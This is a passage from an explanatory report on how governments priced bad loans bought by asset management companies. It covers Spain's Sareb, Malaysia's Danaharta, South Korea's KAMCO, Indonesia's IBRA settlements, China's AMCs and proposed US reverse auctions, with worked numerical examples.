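It also would not have helped with a mistake that showed up in the first year's accounts. Some of the loans were participating loans, which the borrower repays only after its ordinary creditors. Sareb concluded that it was unlikely to recover what it had paid for them, since most of the borrowers were in deep financial trouble, and wrote them down by €259 million. None of the categories in the table separates these loans from ordinary ones. The mistake didn't require the banks to hide anything, since the loan contracts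 stated the ranking and a buyer who read them would have offered much less.

### Valuing the assets individually after all

In a circular issued in September 2015, the Bank of Spain (2015) required Sareb to value its assets individually rather than rely on category averages in its accounts. Independent appraisers had to value each property at least every three years, with a different appraiser each time. Sareb could use samples or automatic models for finished homes and some shops. It generally had to value an unsecured loan at zero once the borrower had been in arrears for more than 18 months.

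The circular softened the effect by letting Sareb set gains against losses within each of five broad groups of assets. The Bank of Spain argued that Sareb had bought all the assets for a single price, so its books overvalued some and undervalued others from the start. Suppose Sareb had paid €20 each for two plots and appraisers valued them at €32 and €6. Ordinary accounting would record a loss of €14 on the second plot and ignore the gain on the first. Under the circular, Sareb would record a loss of only €2.

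The problem arose when Sareb sold the first plot. It booked a €12 profit that year, which left the second plot alone in the accounts at €20. This is the uninformed buyer's problem in reverse. Investors bought the assets worth more than their book price, and Sareb kept the rest. Its 28% gross margin on property in 2013 is therefore weak evidence of whether it had paid a fair price for the whole portfolio, because it came from the properties that buyers wanted.

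The Commission's evaluators expected the new rules to bring higher write-downs in 2015 and 2016, and warned that Sareb might have to convert subordinated debt into shares. In 2017 the Bank of Spain changed the rules again, so that Sareb charged write-downs directly to its capital and recorded them in its profit and loss account only in years when it made a profit. Its annual results after 2017 therefore do not show the full fall in value of the assets it still held.

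### From a private company to public debt

Sareb had started with €1.2 billion of share capital and €3.6 billion of subordinated debt to absorb losses before the state-guaranteed bonds did. The FROB held 45% of the shares. Banks that had not needed rescuing, along with insurers, held nearly all the rest. Santander put in about €0.8 billion in shares and subordinated debt. The state kept its stake below half partly to keep Sareb's debt out of the public accounts, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the arrangement in 2013.

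NAMA gave its subordinated debt to the banks that sold it loans, whereas Sareb's first-loss capital came from shareholders that had sold it none. That capital protected taxpayers up to a point but gave the selling banks no reason to be careful with their figures.

Sareb lost €261 million in 2013 and €585 million in 2014, more than planned in both years. Its founders had projected a return on equity of 14% to 15% a year under what they called a conservative scenario. By 2020 its finances were so weak that the government changed the law to let it keep operating with negative capital. Sareb (2022) said the change let it sell assets worth less than it had paid for them, whereas before it had concentrated on selling its best ones.

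Until then every sale below cost had reduced its capital, just as it does for a bank. Sareb (2021) said it had cut back on bulk loan sales in 2019 because it could not afford the discounts that buyers of large portfolios expected. Bloomberg reported that Sareb's board, made up largely of bank representatives, had rejected an offer from Goldman Sachs for a large portfolio the year before. People familiar with the matter said the banks feared flooding the market, while Jaime Echegoyen, who ran Sareb, blamed the size of the discount. Sareb kept the assets and went on paying to look after them.

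In 2021 Eurostat reversed its view and moved Sareb into the public accounts. A decree of January 2022 removed the limit on state ownership (Sareb 2023), and the FROB took a majority of the shares that April. By the end of 2021 Sareb had repaid about a third of its bonds and still owed €33.7 billion.

The state has since turned part of the portfolio into a housing programme. During 2025, Sareb (2025) worked with SEPES, the state land agency, to choose homes and land for a public housing stock. In June 2026, Europa Press' *Sareb transferirá a Casa 47 casi 4.100 viviendas en Andalucía* (2026) reported that almost 4,100 homes in Andalusia would go to Casa 47, the state housing company. Qué!'s *La vivienda pública de Casa 47 arranca con 20.000 millones de deuda* (2026), published in November, puts the national total at 40,000 homes and says that Sareb will be liquidated in 2027 with €20.6 billion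 of debt unpaid. Qué! is a small news site, but its debt figure fits the earlier ones. It implies that Sareb repaid about €2.6 billion a year after 2021, which is less than the total revenue of €3.1 billion that Sareb's *Informe Anual 2024* (2025) gives for 2024.

That shortfall is more than four times the original cushion. Shareholders and holders of subordinated debt rank behind the guaranteed bonds, so they lose everything, and the state owes the rest.

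### How much of the loss was the price

Sareb's lost cushion of €4.8 billion and its unpaid debt of €20.6 billion add up to a total loss of about €25.4 billion, half of what it paid the banks. The costs in its 2013 accounts allow a rough breakdown of this loss.

Interest came to €1.27 billion that year, or 2.5% of the purchase price. If Sareb had paid that rate throughout, on a debt that fell evenly from €50.8 billion to €20.6 billion over 14 years, interest would have cost about €12.5 billion. Running costs were €401 million in 2013, and at that level they would add €5.6 billion over the 14 years, a little under half of it in fees to the firms that managed and sold the assets. The remaining €7 billion or so is how much less the loans and properties brought in than Sareb had paid for them.

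The €7 billion could be too low or too high. Sareb soon replaced its first bonds with cheaper ones, so it may have paid less interest than estimated, and each euro less of interest means a euro more lost on the assets. But some of the shortfall may come from giving homes away for housing policy. If Casa 47 pays nothing for its 40,000 homes, and they are worth €100,000 each, that accounts for €4 billion.

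Sareb's interest bill was tied to the price it paid. The Bank of Spain was supposed to have deducted the cost of financing and managing the assets when it set the percentages. At the 2013 rates, an asset that Sareb held for seven years had to bring in, including rent, about 25% more than Sareb paid for it to cover interest and running costs. Sareb had borrowed the whole purchase price, so overpaying by €10 billion would by itself have added up to €3.5 billion of interest over 14 years.

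The management contracts directly cost Sareb less than interest did. At first the selling banks kept managing the assets, for €196 million in management and sales fees in 2013, but the Commission's evaluators were told that the banks had little incentive to sell them. At the end of 2014 Sareb awarded new contracts to specialised companies. Bloomberg found that these companies were often unwilling to accept low prices because their commissions depended on the prices they obtained. One would-be buyer of a plot on the Costa del Sol gave up after 18 months of talks with nine people. Sales lost this way can't be quantified, but each one added to Sareb's interest bill.

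Some of Sareb's early losses came from the property market, which was still falling when it bought its assets. It had to revise its business plan within months. But Spanish house prices began to rise in 2014 and were still rising five years later, while Sareb's capital turned negative. Sareb was left with assets such as half-built estates and plots outside towns that had stopped growing, and house prices are a poor guide to their value. The prices it paid assumed that these assets would recover too.

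The Commission's evaluators wrote in 2016 that, given the size of the haircuts, it was difficult to conclude that larger ones were needed. That conclusion is much easier to reach now, after ten more years of interest and selling costs and with €20.6 billion that Sareb cannot repay.

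## Malaysia and South Korea: prices settled after the sale

In 2010 NAMA bought many of its loans at interim prices that applied only until its valuers had finished, and Sareb paid percentages that were meant to be final. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the agencies in Malaysia and South Korea used contingent prices, which left more to be settled after the sale. Malaysia's agency, Danaharta, paid a cautious price and promised the selling bank most of any later gain, which protected the bank against selling too cheaply. South Korea's agency, KAMCO, began with a generous provisional price but could hand loans back, which protected it against paying too much.

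### Danaharta made one offer for each loan

The Malaysian government set up Danaharta in June 1998 to buy bad loans before banks failed, so the agency relied mostly on willing sellers. It took over loans between August 1998 and March 2001. The New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Asset Management Programs*, a collection of case studies on financial crises, puts bad loans at about 11% of all bank lending when the transfers began. Danaharta bought only loans above RM5 million (about $1.3 million at the time), which made up over 70% of the banking system's bad loans.

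The World Bank's *Public Asset Management Companies* (2016) describes how Danaharta set its prices. For a loan backed by property, it had the property newly appraised and offered 95% of the market value. For a loan backed by shares, it started from the share price or the company's net assets and adjusted for how much control the shares carried. For an unsecured loan, it offered 10% of the principal, an arbitrary figure. Danaharta did not use the seller's own valuation, and it made a single offer for each loan, with no negotiation.

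Unlike Ireland's, the formula for property had no uplift for long-term value, so a bank that accepted the offer was selling at a mid-crash price. That gave banks a good reason to refuse, so the Malaysian authorities made refusing expensive and gave sellers a share of the recovery.

### What it cost to refuse

Banks that took capital from the state had to sell their bad loans to Danaharta. Other banks with more than 10% of their loans in default could refuse an offer, but then had to write the loan down to 80% of the price offered. *Public asset management companies in East Asia* (Fung, George and colleagues, 2004) describes this rule as part of strong pressure from the central bank's supervisors.

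Suppose a borrower owes 100 on a loan that the bank carries at 75. An appraiser values the property securing it at 60, so Danaharta offers 57. If the bank sells, it loses 18, and the central bank lets it spread that loss over up to five years. If the bank refuses, it must write the loan down to 45.6, for a loss of 29.4, and still has to collect the loan.

The extra 11.4 is an accounting loss, and the bank gets it back if it later collects 57. So the penalty mainly hurt banks that wanted to avoid admitting a loss. A bank that thought the loan was worth more than the offer, and had enough capital to wait, could still keep it. Even with the penalty, banks rejected offers on about RM8 billion of loans, nearly 30% by value, and accepted offers on almost RM20 billion.

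The penalty had a weakness, though. If the appraisal was too low, the bank was worse off whether it sold or refused, and only a later payment could correct this.

### One loan through the sharing rule

When Danaharta had finished with a loan, it deducted what it had spent on recovering and holding it. If the rest came to more than the purchase price, the bank received 80% of the surplus and Danaharta kept 20%. If it came to less, Danaharta bore the whole loss. For the loan that it bought at 57, the rule works out like this:

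| Danaharta collects, after costs | Later payment to the bank | Bank receives in total | Danaharta's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 57 | −17 |
| 57 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| 77 | 16 | 73 | +4 |
| 97 | 32 | 89 | +8 |

If the loan was sold for 57 and brings in 77, the price was 20 too low, but the bank loses only 4. Danaharta could therefore use crisis prices without taking most of the eventual recovery from the sellers. If the loan brings in only 40, however, the bank still keeps the full 57, including the overpayment of 17.

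Danaharta made an exception for about a tenth of its portfolio, large loans that were expensive or contentious to value. It paid the full amount owed on these loans, or a set percentage, and could claim the difference from the bank if it collected less than it had paid.

### Why a bank would sell its good loans

The sharing rule also changes which loans a bank is willing to sell. In the earlier example of the uninformed buyer, where a bank's loans were worth anything from 0 to 100, the agency could not break even at any fixed price unless it could recover twice as much as the bank.

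Suppose the agency now offers 35 for every loan, shares gains as Danaharta did, and can collect a quarter more than the bank could, after costs. On a good loan, from which the bank would have collected 80, the agency collects 100. The bank gets 35 at the start and 80% of the remaining 65, which is 52, so it ends up with 87, or 7 more than if it had kept the loan.

This is true of every loan on the bank's books. The bank gets 80% of a sum that is 125% of what it could have collected, so it receives as much as it could have collected itself, plus a fifth of the initial price, which is 7 here. It gains even more on the worst loans, because it keeps the whole initial price of 35. The bank therefore has no reason to hold anything back.

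The agency loses money on loans that bring in less than 35, and these losses average 4.9 per loan across the whole portfolio. Its one-fifth share of the gains on the other loans averages 6.5 on the same basis, so it makes an average profit of about 1.6 per loan.

But the initial offer has to be low. The agency recovers 62.5 on the average loan, yet it cannot offer more than about 39, because it bears all of the losses and keeps only a fifth of the gains. If it offers 35, the bank receives another 26 on average, but only some years later, which doesn't help a bank that needs capital now. So the rule works less well for a bank on the edge of insolvency than for one that is fairly sound and worried about selling too cheaply, like many of those that Danaharta bought from.

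The calculation also assumes that the bank trusts the agency's accounts. After the sale, only the agency knows what it collected and which costs it deducted. The agency also has less reason to work hard once its collections pass the purchase price, because it then keeps only a fifth of each extra ringgit instead of all of it. Danaharta published regular reports on its operations and set performance targets that affected its staff's pay, which should have helped with both problems.

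### What Danaharta recovered and what it paid out

The Star's *Final 58% recovery for Danaharta* (2005) reported the agency's final recovery rate, which its managing director, Zukri Samat, compared with 20% to 50% at similar agencies in Asia. The 58% covers both the loans Danaharta bought and about RM28 billion of loans from two failed banks, which it managed for the state and paid nothing for. It recovered 65% of what borrowers owed on the managed loans, including accrued interest, and 49% on the loans it bought.

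Danaharta paid RM9.0 billion ($2.4 billion) for loans with a face value of about RM19.8 billion, an average haircut of 54%. It recovered RM11.1 billion, or 23% more than it had paid. But it had paid the banks in bonds that ran for at least five years, and the 23% margin would cover only three or four years of interest on them. Danaharta closed in 2005 with an accumulated loss of RM1.1 billion, even though it also had income from the loans it managed. *Public Asset Management Companies* suggests that the haircut may not have been deep enough.

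Under the sharing rule, Danaharta paid the banks RM0.8 billion, about 9% of the original price. If that was 80% of the surplus, the loans that made a gain produced a surplus of about RM1.0 billion, and Danaharta kept RM0.2 billion. The payments to banks equaled almost three quarters of Danaharta's final loss.

Danaharta could have paid less by subtracting the losses on each bank's loans from the gains before sharing anything. In the example above, a bank that sold two loans at 57 each, one of which brought in 37 and the other 77, would then have received nothing more, instead of 16. But a bank that expected losses on its worse loans to cancel the gains on its better ones would have had less reason to sell the better ones. Sharing gains loan by loan attracts better loans but leaves the agency with more of the losses.

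### KAMCO's provisional prices

KAMCO had existed since 1962 as a subsidiary of South Korea's state development bank. In November 1997 the government gave it a fund for buying bad loans, and it bought the first ones within days of the enabling law. The fund stopped buying five years later, after taking over more than 300,000 loans. KAMCO had paid $33 billion for them, or 36% of the $92 billion that borrowers owed.

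At first KAMCO didn't have time to value each loan, so it bought loans in bulk using a rough formula and settled the individual prices later. For an ordinary secured loan, it paid 70% to 75% of the value of the collateral, after deducting the claims of any lender that ranked ahead. For an unsecured loan, it paid 10% to 20% of the amount owed if repayment was doubtful, and 1% to 3% if the bank had largely given up on being repaid.

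For example, a borrower owes 100 on a building that an appraiser values at 90, and another lender has the first claim on 10 of that. The collateral is worth 80 to the bank, and KAMCO pays between 56 and 60. If a closer look later shows a substantially lower value, KAMCO can return the loan and get its money back, and if the value proves much higher, the bank can ask for the loan back.

Because it had that right, KAMCO could afford to pay a price that was probably too high. It paid about 65% of the amount owed on the loans it bought in the last weeks of 1997, but only 24% on those it bought in 1999. The sellers needed the money because the government was pressing banks to reach a capital ratio of 8%. KAMCO paid mainly in state-guaranteed bonds, which counted as risk-free in that ratio.

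### Why KAMCO switched to final prices

From September 1998, KAMCO bought ordinary loans at fixed percentages and did not revise the price afterwards. It paid 45% of the collateral value for a secured loan and 3% of the amount owed for an unsecured one. Banks were free to refuse. The loan in the example would now sell for 36. For loans to companies in court receivership, KAMCO kept using provisional prices until mid-1999. After that, it estimated the cash each loan would produce and paid the present value of that cash.

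*Public Asset Management Companies* attributes the change to the calmer market. By late 1998 both sides had more time, experience and information, so they could agree on a realistic price at the start. KAMCO probably had a practical reason as well. It wanted to sell its loans on to investors, and in 1999 it began issuing securities backed by them. Investors would not pay much for a loan that the original bank might still reclaim.

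KAMCO paid 45% of the collateral's appraised value, whereas Sareb applied its percentages to the value in the banks' books. KAMCO's method therefore did not reward reckless lenders, as long as the appraisal was sound. The 3% it paid for unsecured loans was cruder, because a bank could sell the hopeless ones and keep any from which it expected to recover more than 3%. But at such a low price, KAMCO had little to lose.

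### How much money came back

By the end of 2002, KAMCO had dealt with about three fifths of its loans. Returned loans made up a large part of these, as the following figures in billions of dollars show:

| | Borrowers owed | KAMCO paid | KAMCO received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that went back to the sellers | 16.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| All other loans it had dealt with | 37.8 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Total | 53.9 | 22.1 | 25.2 |

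The sellers returned $8.5 billion to KAMCO, about a quarter of what it had paid for loans since 1997. In Malaysia, the later payments under the sharing rule went from the agency to the sellers and were proportionally much smaller. Overall, KAMCO recovered 47% of the amount owed, or 44% excluding the returned loans. A table in *Public Asset Management Companies* shows that KAMCO got back the price it had paid for the returned loans, which was 53% of face value, although the text puts that recovery at 100% of face value.

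KAMCO had paid 36% of the amount owed for the loans that it kept and resolved, and a much higher share for the loans that were returned. If it had kept the returned loans and recovered 44% of the amount owed, as it did on the rest, it would have collected $7.1 billion and lost about $1.4 billion, over two fifths of the $3.2 billion profit it had made on its loans by then. Returning them may have saved more or less than this, because the figures combine bad loans that KAMCO sent back with good ones that the banks reclaimed.

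KAMCO got back exactly what it had paid for the returned loans, and no interest appears in the figures. In the meantime, the banks had held state-guaranteed bonds, on which the government paid the interest. For these loans, the sale was close to an emergency loan of safe assets to the banks. Fung and colleagues similarly write that the options injected government-backed assets into the system when it needed them.

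The right of return did not make KAMCO profitable overall. Its operating costs were about 30% of what it collected, and its fund had a $5.7 billion deficit at the end of 2002. Some of the cost was a political choice. After Daewoo, one of the country's largest conglomerates, collapsed, the government told KAMCO to buy Daewoo bonds from foreign creditors and investment trusts at inflated prices to get them to agree to a quick restructuring. Everyone involved knew the price was too high, so better information from the sellers would have made no difference.

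### A sale that the bank may have to undo

Fung and colleagues warn that a right of return, like a clawback, can leave the seller exposed to loans it has supposedly sold. The effect on a bank's capital can be large.

Suppose a bank has capital of 80 and risky assets of 1,000, so its capital ratio is 8%. It sells the agency a loan, carried on its books at 60, for 60 in risk-free bonds. Its risky assets fall to 940, and the ratio rises to 8.5%. A year later the agency finds that the loan was worth only 40 and returns it. The bank gives back the bonds, and its capital falls to 60 and its ratio to 6.1%. For that year, the bank's accounts showed it as sound even though it already had the loss.

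South Korean banks could bear this partly because the economy had begun to recover by mid-1999, when many of the early purchases were still open to settlement. Irish banks would have had a much harder time. If NAMA had been able to return any loan that had lost value, it could have sent back a great many in 2011 and 2012, after the state had already recapitalized the banks. Agencies most want to return loans when sellers are least able to pay for them.

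Danaharta's rule avoided this problem. A bank that sold under the ordinary terms could receive more money later but never had to give any back, so its accounts carried no further liability from the day of the sale. The state took the whole risk of overpaying. Someone has to bear that risk under either arrangement, and an agency that wants to relieve the banks completely has to bear it itself.

The right of return gives sellers a reason to report honestly. If a bank exaggerates the value of a building and the loan comes back at the price the bank received, the bank gains only a temporary improvement in its accounts. The agency does not have to show that anyone lied. Danaharta's sharing rule gives no such incentive, because a bank that is overpaid keeps the money. Danaharta could manage without that incentive because it took its values from fresh appraisals, though for unsecured loans it had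 only its flat 10%.

A right of return that depends on a loan's value at settlement also punishes banks for falls in the property market, because honestly described loans are sent back along with the others. An agency could avoid this by returning only loans whose stated value was wrong on the day of the sale. The bank would then be responsible for its own figures, while the state would bear later changes in the market. This rule is easy enough to apply to a missing mortgage or an overstated rent, because the documents show what was true on the day. It is much harder to apply to the value of a half-built hotel in the middle of a crash, since the two sides would have to agree afterwards on a price that nobody could establish at the time.

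## Indonesia and China: the state accepted the sellers' figures

Danaharta and KAMCO priced most loans from the collateral. Indonesia's agency also took over loans, but its most disputed deals were with former bank owners who gave the state companies and land to settle their debts. The state credited the owners for these assets at values that did not reflect the crisis, and promised to drop its claims against them. China did not use valuations.

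Indonesia's output fell by 13% in 1998. As depositors withdrew their money, the central bank, Bank Indonesia, kept banks open with emergency loans known as BLBI, and the government guaranteed the banks' debts. Many bank owners diverted the loans to their other businesses. *Indonesia as a weak state?* (Busch, 2019), which draws on state audits and interviews with officials, reports that at Bank Dagang Negara Indonesia (BDNI) over 90% of the emergency loans went to companies in the owner's group. *Dealing with Bank System Failure* (McLeod) estimates that the public lost about 40% of a year's output from the collapse and the bailout.

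In January 1998 the government set up the Indonesian Bank Restructuring Agency (IBRA) to take over failing banks. The state became liable for those banks' debts and held the owners responsible for misused emergency loans and for lending to their own companies beyond the legal limit.

### One month to negotiate

The owners risked prosecution, but the government had little faith in its own courts. It also needed cash, and it had promised the International Monetary Fund a plan for recovering the emergency loans within four weeks. In August 1998 the cabinet approved out-of-court settlements. Negotiators had about a month, and the biggest owners signed in late September.

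Under the main type of contract, an owner handed over assets that IBRA accepted as enough to cover the debt. Five owners signed such contracts, for debts of Rp89.9 trillion, or about $9 billion. They did not guarantee what the assets would sell for, so the state bore any shortfall, and critics complained that any surplus would go back to the owner. Danaharta also let sellers keep most of the gains and bear none of the losses, but its starting price was 95% of an appraisal made during the crisis. Owners who plainly could not cover their debts signed a different contract and personally guaranteed the rest.

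### Values for an economy without a crisis

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, and two Indonesian state firms, Danareksa and Bahana, valued the companies as IBRA's advisers. They estimated each company's present value by forecasting its cash flows, but they used the finance ministry's assumption that economic and political conditions were normal.

Suppose a company earns 10 in a normal year and its owner wants a return of 10%. In a normal economy it is worth 100. If it earns only 4 a year for five years before profits recover in full, it is worth 77 at the same 10%, and an investor who wants 20% would pay 32. The Indonesian method gives 100. That is more generous than the long-term economic value that the European Commission later allowed, because the method leaves out the years of low profit as well as the extra return that investors demand in a crisis.

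Muhammad Syahrial, a former IBRA official, told Busch that nobody had an obvious way to value the companies in 1998, and that both sides had to agree on a method. That is a fair reason to use a formula, but it doesn't justify this one. Another senior official said that the advisers on the largest settlements earned a percentage of the value they put on the assets. IBRA's chairman at the time was also still the head of Danareksa.

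The owners' figures also helped determine how much they owed. IBRA calculated the debt of Sjamsul Nursalim, BDNI's owner, by subtracting the bank's assets from its liabilities, using unaudited and incomplete data:

- The bank's liabilities came to Rp47.3 trillion.
- IBRA credited Nursalim with Rp18.9 trillion of bank assets, which left him owing Rp28.4 trillion.
- Those assets included Rp4.8 trillion of loans to farmers at his own shrimp farm, which IBRA later cut by 80%. If it had made that cut at the start, he would have owed about Rp3.8 trillion more.

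IBRA's internal audits had valued BDNI's assets at Rp5.8 trillion, against Rp33.6 trillion in the bank's books. The audits may not have covered the same assets as the settlement, but the gap was large enough to need an explanation. State auditors later found that IBRA had also understated what other owners owed, including by Rp4.5 trillion on debts of Rp15.5 trillion for one group of 21 banks. In 2002 the government decided to honour the contracts as they stood.

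### The Salim settlement

The largest settlement was with the Salim Group, a conglomerate that owned most of Bank Central Asia, the country's biggest private bank. IBRA had taken the bank over in May 1998 after riots and a run on its deposits.

| Salim settlement | Rp trillion |
|---|---|
| What the group owed | 52.7 |
| Agreed value of the assets it handed over | 52.6 |
| A later valuation of those assets | 24 |
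| What the state recovered | 19.4 |

The state recovered 36.8% of the debt and lost about Rp33 trillion. About Rp29 trillion of that loss had already shown up in the later valuation, so poor selling explains only a small part of it.

It is harder to say how much of the Rp29 trillion came from the original method and how much from the slump. Busch places the main falls in value between 2000 and 2002, when IBRA's representatives were already managing the companies. But by April 2000 IBRA estimated that the assets from all the settlements had lost around 70% of their value. Such a large early drop suggests that both the starting figure and the managers contributed to the loss.

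The owners also had some choice over which assets to give up. The Salim family handed over only 2.5% of Indofood, a food company that one IBRA official called the family's "cash cow". In 1999 the family sold a majority stake to a related company in Hong Kong for $650 million, none of which went to the government.

IBRA sold the Salim assets through a holding company, Holdiko. *Assets* (2015), a chapter in a history of the group, explains that two Salim companies formally owned Holdiko but had pledged their shares to IBRA, which appointed Holdiko's managers. Holdiko worked better than the four similar companies set up for other owners.

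Even so, IBRA was under pressure to sell because the state budget included a revenue target for it each year. In 2001 it rushed the sale of Indomobil, Salim's car business, to meet its target. It also barred former owners from buying their assets back. This stopped them from profiting twice, but it excluded the people who knew the companies best and might have paid the most.

### Checking a valuation with its own assumptions

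Nursalim's settlement turned out worse. His shrimp farm, Dipasena, accounted for nearly three quarters of the value of the companies he handed over.

| Nursalim's companies | Agreed in 1998 (Rp trillion) | Recalculated by the same method | Sale proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipasena shrimp farm | 20.0 | 19.0 | 0.2 |
| Petrochemicals, tyres and wheels | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Bahana and Danareksa, two of the original valuers, did the recalculation and got a total 8.5% below the agreed one. The accounting firm Ernst & Young used the same method and found no shortfall. Yet in 2000 PwC, which planned the sale of the companies, valued them at Rp1.4 trillion, about 5% of the agreed figure. Repeating the calculation with the same assumption about the economy could catch arithmetic errors, but not the larger error in the assumption itself.

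The state sold Dipasena in 2007 to a Thai company for Rp220 billion, 1.1% of its agreed value. Syahrial, who by then ran the state company that sold it, told Busch that whoever had accepted the valuation "was lied to". Busch thinks the worsening economy explains most of the gap between the early valuations, but it can hardly explain all of a 99% loss. The farm had run out of working capital and competent managers, and another official thought it had always been too big to control disease and labour disputes. Nobody had done the financial and legal due diligence that might have found some of these problems in 1998.

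Counting Dipasena at its sale price, the state recovered 10% of Nursalim's debt. It recovered 27% across all the settlements, compared with 19% on the bad loans IBRA sold, so taking companies from the owners was not necessarily the wrong choice.

### A release that was hard to undo

In return for the assets, the contracts released owners from further claims over their banks. The attorney general was also supposed to promise not to prosecute owners who met the terms, but he refused to sign at the last moment. Under Indonesia's civil code, a private settlement also does not stop a public prosecutor from bringing a case. The owners therefore had a release from the agency that had negotiated with them, but could not be sure the rest of the state would respect it.

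IBRA had six months to check the assets and could draw on a reserve of others if the first ones fell short, but it mostly left the reserve alone. The release took effect after six months, before the worst estimates of the assets' value came in. IBRA had taken on hundreds of companies and had little chance of testing their value in that time, with no sale prices for comparison.

Late in 2000 ministers tried to reopen the deals. They demanded more assets and personal guarantees, and the attorney general threatened to prosecute. Many owners stopped cooperating. A new president, Megawati Sukarnoputri, went back to the original contracts, and in December 2002 she ordered IBRA to issue certificates to owners who had met their terms, however little their assets had fetched. Compliance rose from 8% to 77%. Nursalim received his certificate in April 2004.

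The state could have released each owner only in proportion to what his assets brought in. Salim would then have been released from about 37% of its debt. The closest Indonesia came was the contract with a personal guarantee, under which the state recovered 15% from two owners who met its terms and 3% from two who did not. Those owners had lacked enough assets from the start, so their results are weak evidence about the guarantee itself. Busch does report that they had less reason to cooperate, because they expected low sale prices to leave them owing more.

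The inflated values also put IBRA's staff at risk of prosecution. IBRA carried assets at face value to strengthen its hand with debtors, so nearly every sale looked like a loss to the state, and Indonesian corruption law can treat such a loss as a crime without proof that the accused meant to profit. In 2018 a court convicted Syafruddin Temenggung, IBRA's last chairman, over Nursalim's certificate. The Supreme Court acquitted him in July 2019, in the first case the anti-corruption commission had lost.

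### Still collecting in 2026

The government later set up a task force to collect what was still owed from the crisis. By October 2024 the state had obtained assets worth Rp39.3 trillion, about 36% of its Rp110.5 trillion target, according to finance ministry data cited by the legal commentator Hardjuno Wiwoho in Harian Jogja's *BLBI Dinyatakan Lunas, Hardjuno Pertanyakan Hak Tagih Rp110 Triliun* (2026).

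Some of that figure may again rest on estimates. The Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *BLBI Task Force Recovers Rp111.2 Billion in State Assets* includes in the amount "recovered" the estimated value of land that the task force had seized but not yet sold. The target also does not measure what the state lost on the settlements. It covers people who, in the government's view, have not met their obligations, so it excludes owners with certificates, who are treated as having met theirs.

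The task force's mandate expired at the end of 2024. According to Antara News' *Govt pursues BLBI obligors, debtors despite clearing BI debt* (2026), the finance minister, Suahasil Nazara, said in September 2026 that his ministry would keep collecting under a regulation issued that year.

He was announcing that the government had paid off its own side of the debt. *Obligasi BLBI Rp218,3 Triliun Lunas, Obligor Tetap Diburu* (Wahyudi, 2026) reports that a final payment on 24 August cleared the Rp218.3 trillion in bonds that the government had issued to Bank Indonesia to cover the emergency loans. The government made that payment with profits that Bank Indonesia had handed to the treasury, using Rp55 trillion of them according to *Govt settles remaining BLBI-related debt from 1998 crisis* (Khalisha, 2026).

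### China: one owner on both sides of the sale

China's purchases worked like that last payment, on a far larger scale. In 1999 the government set up four asset management companies, Cinda, Huarong, Great Wall and Orient, to relieve the big state banks of bad loans. They bought about 1.4 trillion yuan of these loans (some $170 billion) at face value. Most dated from before 1996, when banks lent largely on government instructions, often to state-owned companies. Fung and colleagues note that China's bad loans had built up over a much longer period than those in the countries hit by the Asian crisis.

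China's government owned both the banks and the AMCs, so the price only determined where the state's loss appeared, as with NAMA and Ireland's nationalised banks. A careful valuation would not have saved the state any money. In Indonesia, however, private owners had to pay one rupiah less for every rupiah of overvaluation.

But a realistic price would have been embarrassing. If the loans were worth a fifth of face value, selling them at that price would have cost the banks about 1.1 trillion yuan. The government had put 270 billion yuan of new capital into the four largest banks in 1998, and it would have needed about four times that amount to cover the loss. Paying face value let it leave the loss in the asset management companies and deal with it later.

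By March 2006, according to official figures, the AMCs had dealt with about 870 billion yuan of the loans and collected about 180 billion in cash. That is 21%, near the bottom of the 20% to 50% range that Fung and colleagues give for public AMCs in East Asia.

The AMCs had paid for about three fifths of the loans with their own ten-year bonds, which the banks held, and had borrowed from the central bank to pay for most of the rest. At 2.25% a year, the interest on some 820 billion yuan of bonds comes to about 185 billion over ten years, as much as all the cash the AMCs had collected by 2006. Fung and colleagues had warned in 2004 that doubts about such bonds called into question how much the sellers' balance sheets had improved. When the Chinese bonds fell due, from 2009, the AMCs could not repay them, and the government extended them for another ten years with the finance ministry's support.

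By then the state was no longer the banks' only owner, because three of the four biggest had sold shares to private investors in 2005 and 2006, with the AMCs' bonds on their books at full value. Without the ministry's support, those investors would have borne part of the loss on loans made a decade or more before they bought in. The support presumably also raised the price the state could get for its own shares, so some of the money came back to it.

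Even while the state owned everything, paying face value meant that nobody had to work out what the loans were worth, so the government learned little about how large the banks' losses were or which managers had made the worst loans. Ireland got that information from NAMA's valuations. Rose (2005), in *A Practical Guide to an Effective National AMC*, warns that a bank relieved of its bad loans but not otherwise changed can make more of them. China's banks needed further large transfers in 2004 and 2005.

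## The United States, Britain and Switzerland: ways to avoid naming a price

In the cases so far, somebody had to put a value on the bad loans, and errors usually cost the state money. In the 2008 crisis, three governments looked for arrangements that depended less on that value. The United States planned to make the sellers bid against each other. Britain left the loans with the bank and insured them against extreme losses. Switzerland bought assets from its biggest bank but made the bank's money absorb losses first.

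### An auction that the worst assets win

In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. Many were mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. Hardly anyone was trading these securities. The Treasury planned to use reverse auctions, in which the buyer announces how much it wants and the sellers compete by accepting lower and lower prices. The Treasury would not have to know beforehand what a security was worth, because it expected to learn this from the bids.

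A reverse auction works only if all the sellers offer the same thing. In a single auction for different securities, the sellers with the worst securities can accept the lowest prices, so the Treasury would do no better than an AMC that offers one price for every loan. The auction specialists Ausubel and Cramton (2008) give an example in *A Troubled Asset Reverse Auction* in which the Treasury pays 30 cents per dollar of face value for securities worth 15 cents on average.

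Ausubel and Cramton therefore proposed starting with a separate auction for each security. All holders of a security have a claim on the same mortgages, so one seller's holding can't be worse than another's. If the Treasury buys half of the security and the price stops at 30, investors who think it is worth less than 30 hold about half of it, and investors who think it is worth more hold the rest. The price is then a reasonable estimate of the value, and the winners include the sellers who most need cash.

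The auction needs several competing holders. A sole owner could end it at the opening price by offering half of the security. Ausubel and Cramton suggested that the Treasury never buy more than the total on offer minus what the three largest sellers had offered. If six holders offered $400 million, $300 million, $200 million and three lots of $100 million, the Treasury would buy at most $300 million. In their simulations, the Treasury could buy only about 8% of a security with four sellers under this rule, and about half with ten.

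For securities with too few owners, they proposed pooled auctions with reference prices. A reference price is an estimate of a security's value, which the Treasury would make partly by fitting a statistical model to the prices from the earlier auctions. Sellers would bid a percentage of the reference price. In one of their examples, the reference prices are 60 for security A and 40 for security B. The auction ends at 90%, so the Treasury pays 54 for A and 36 for B.

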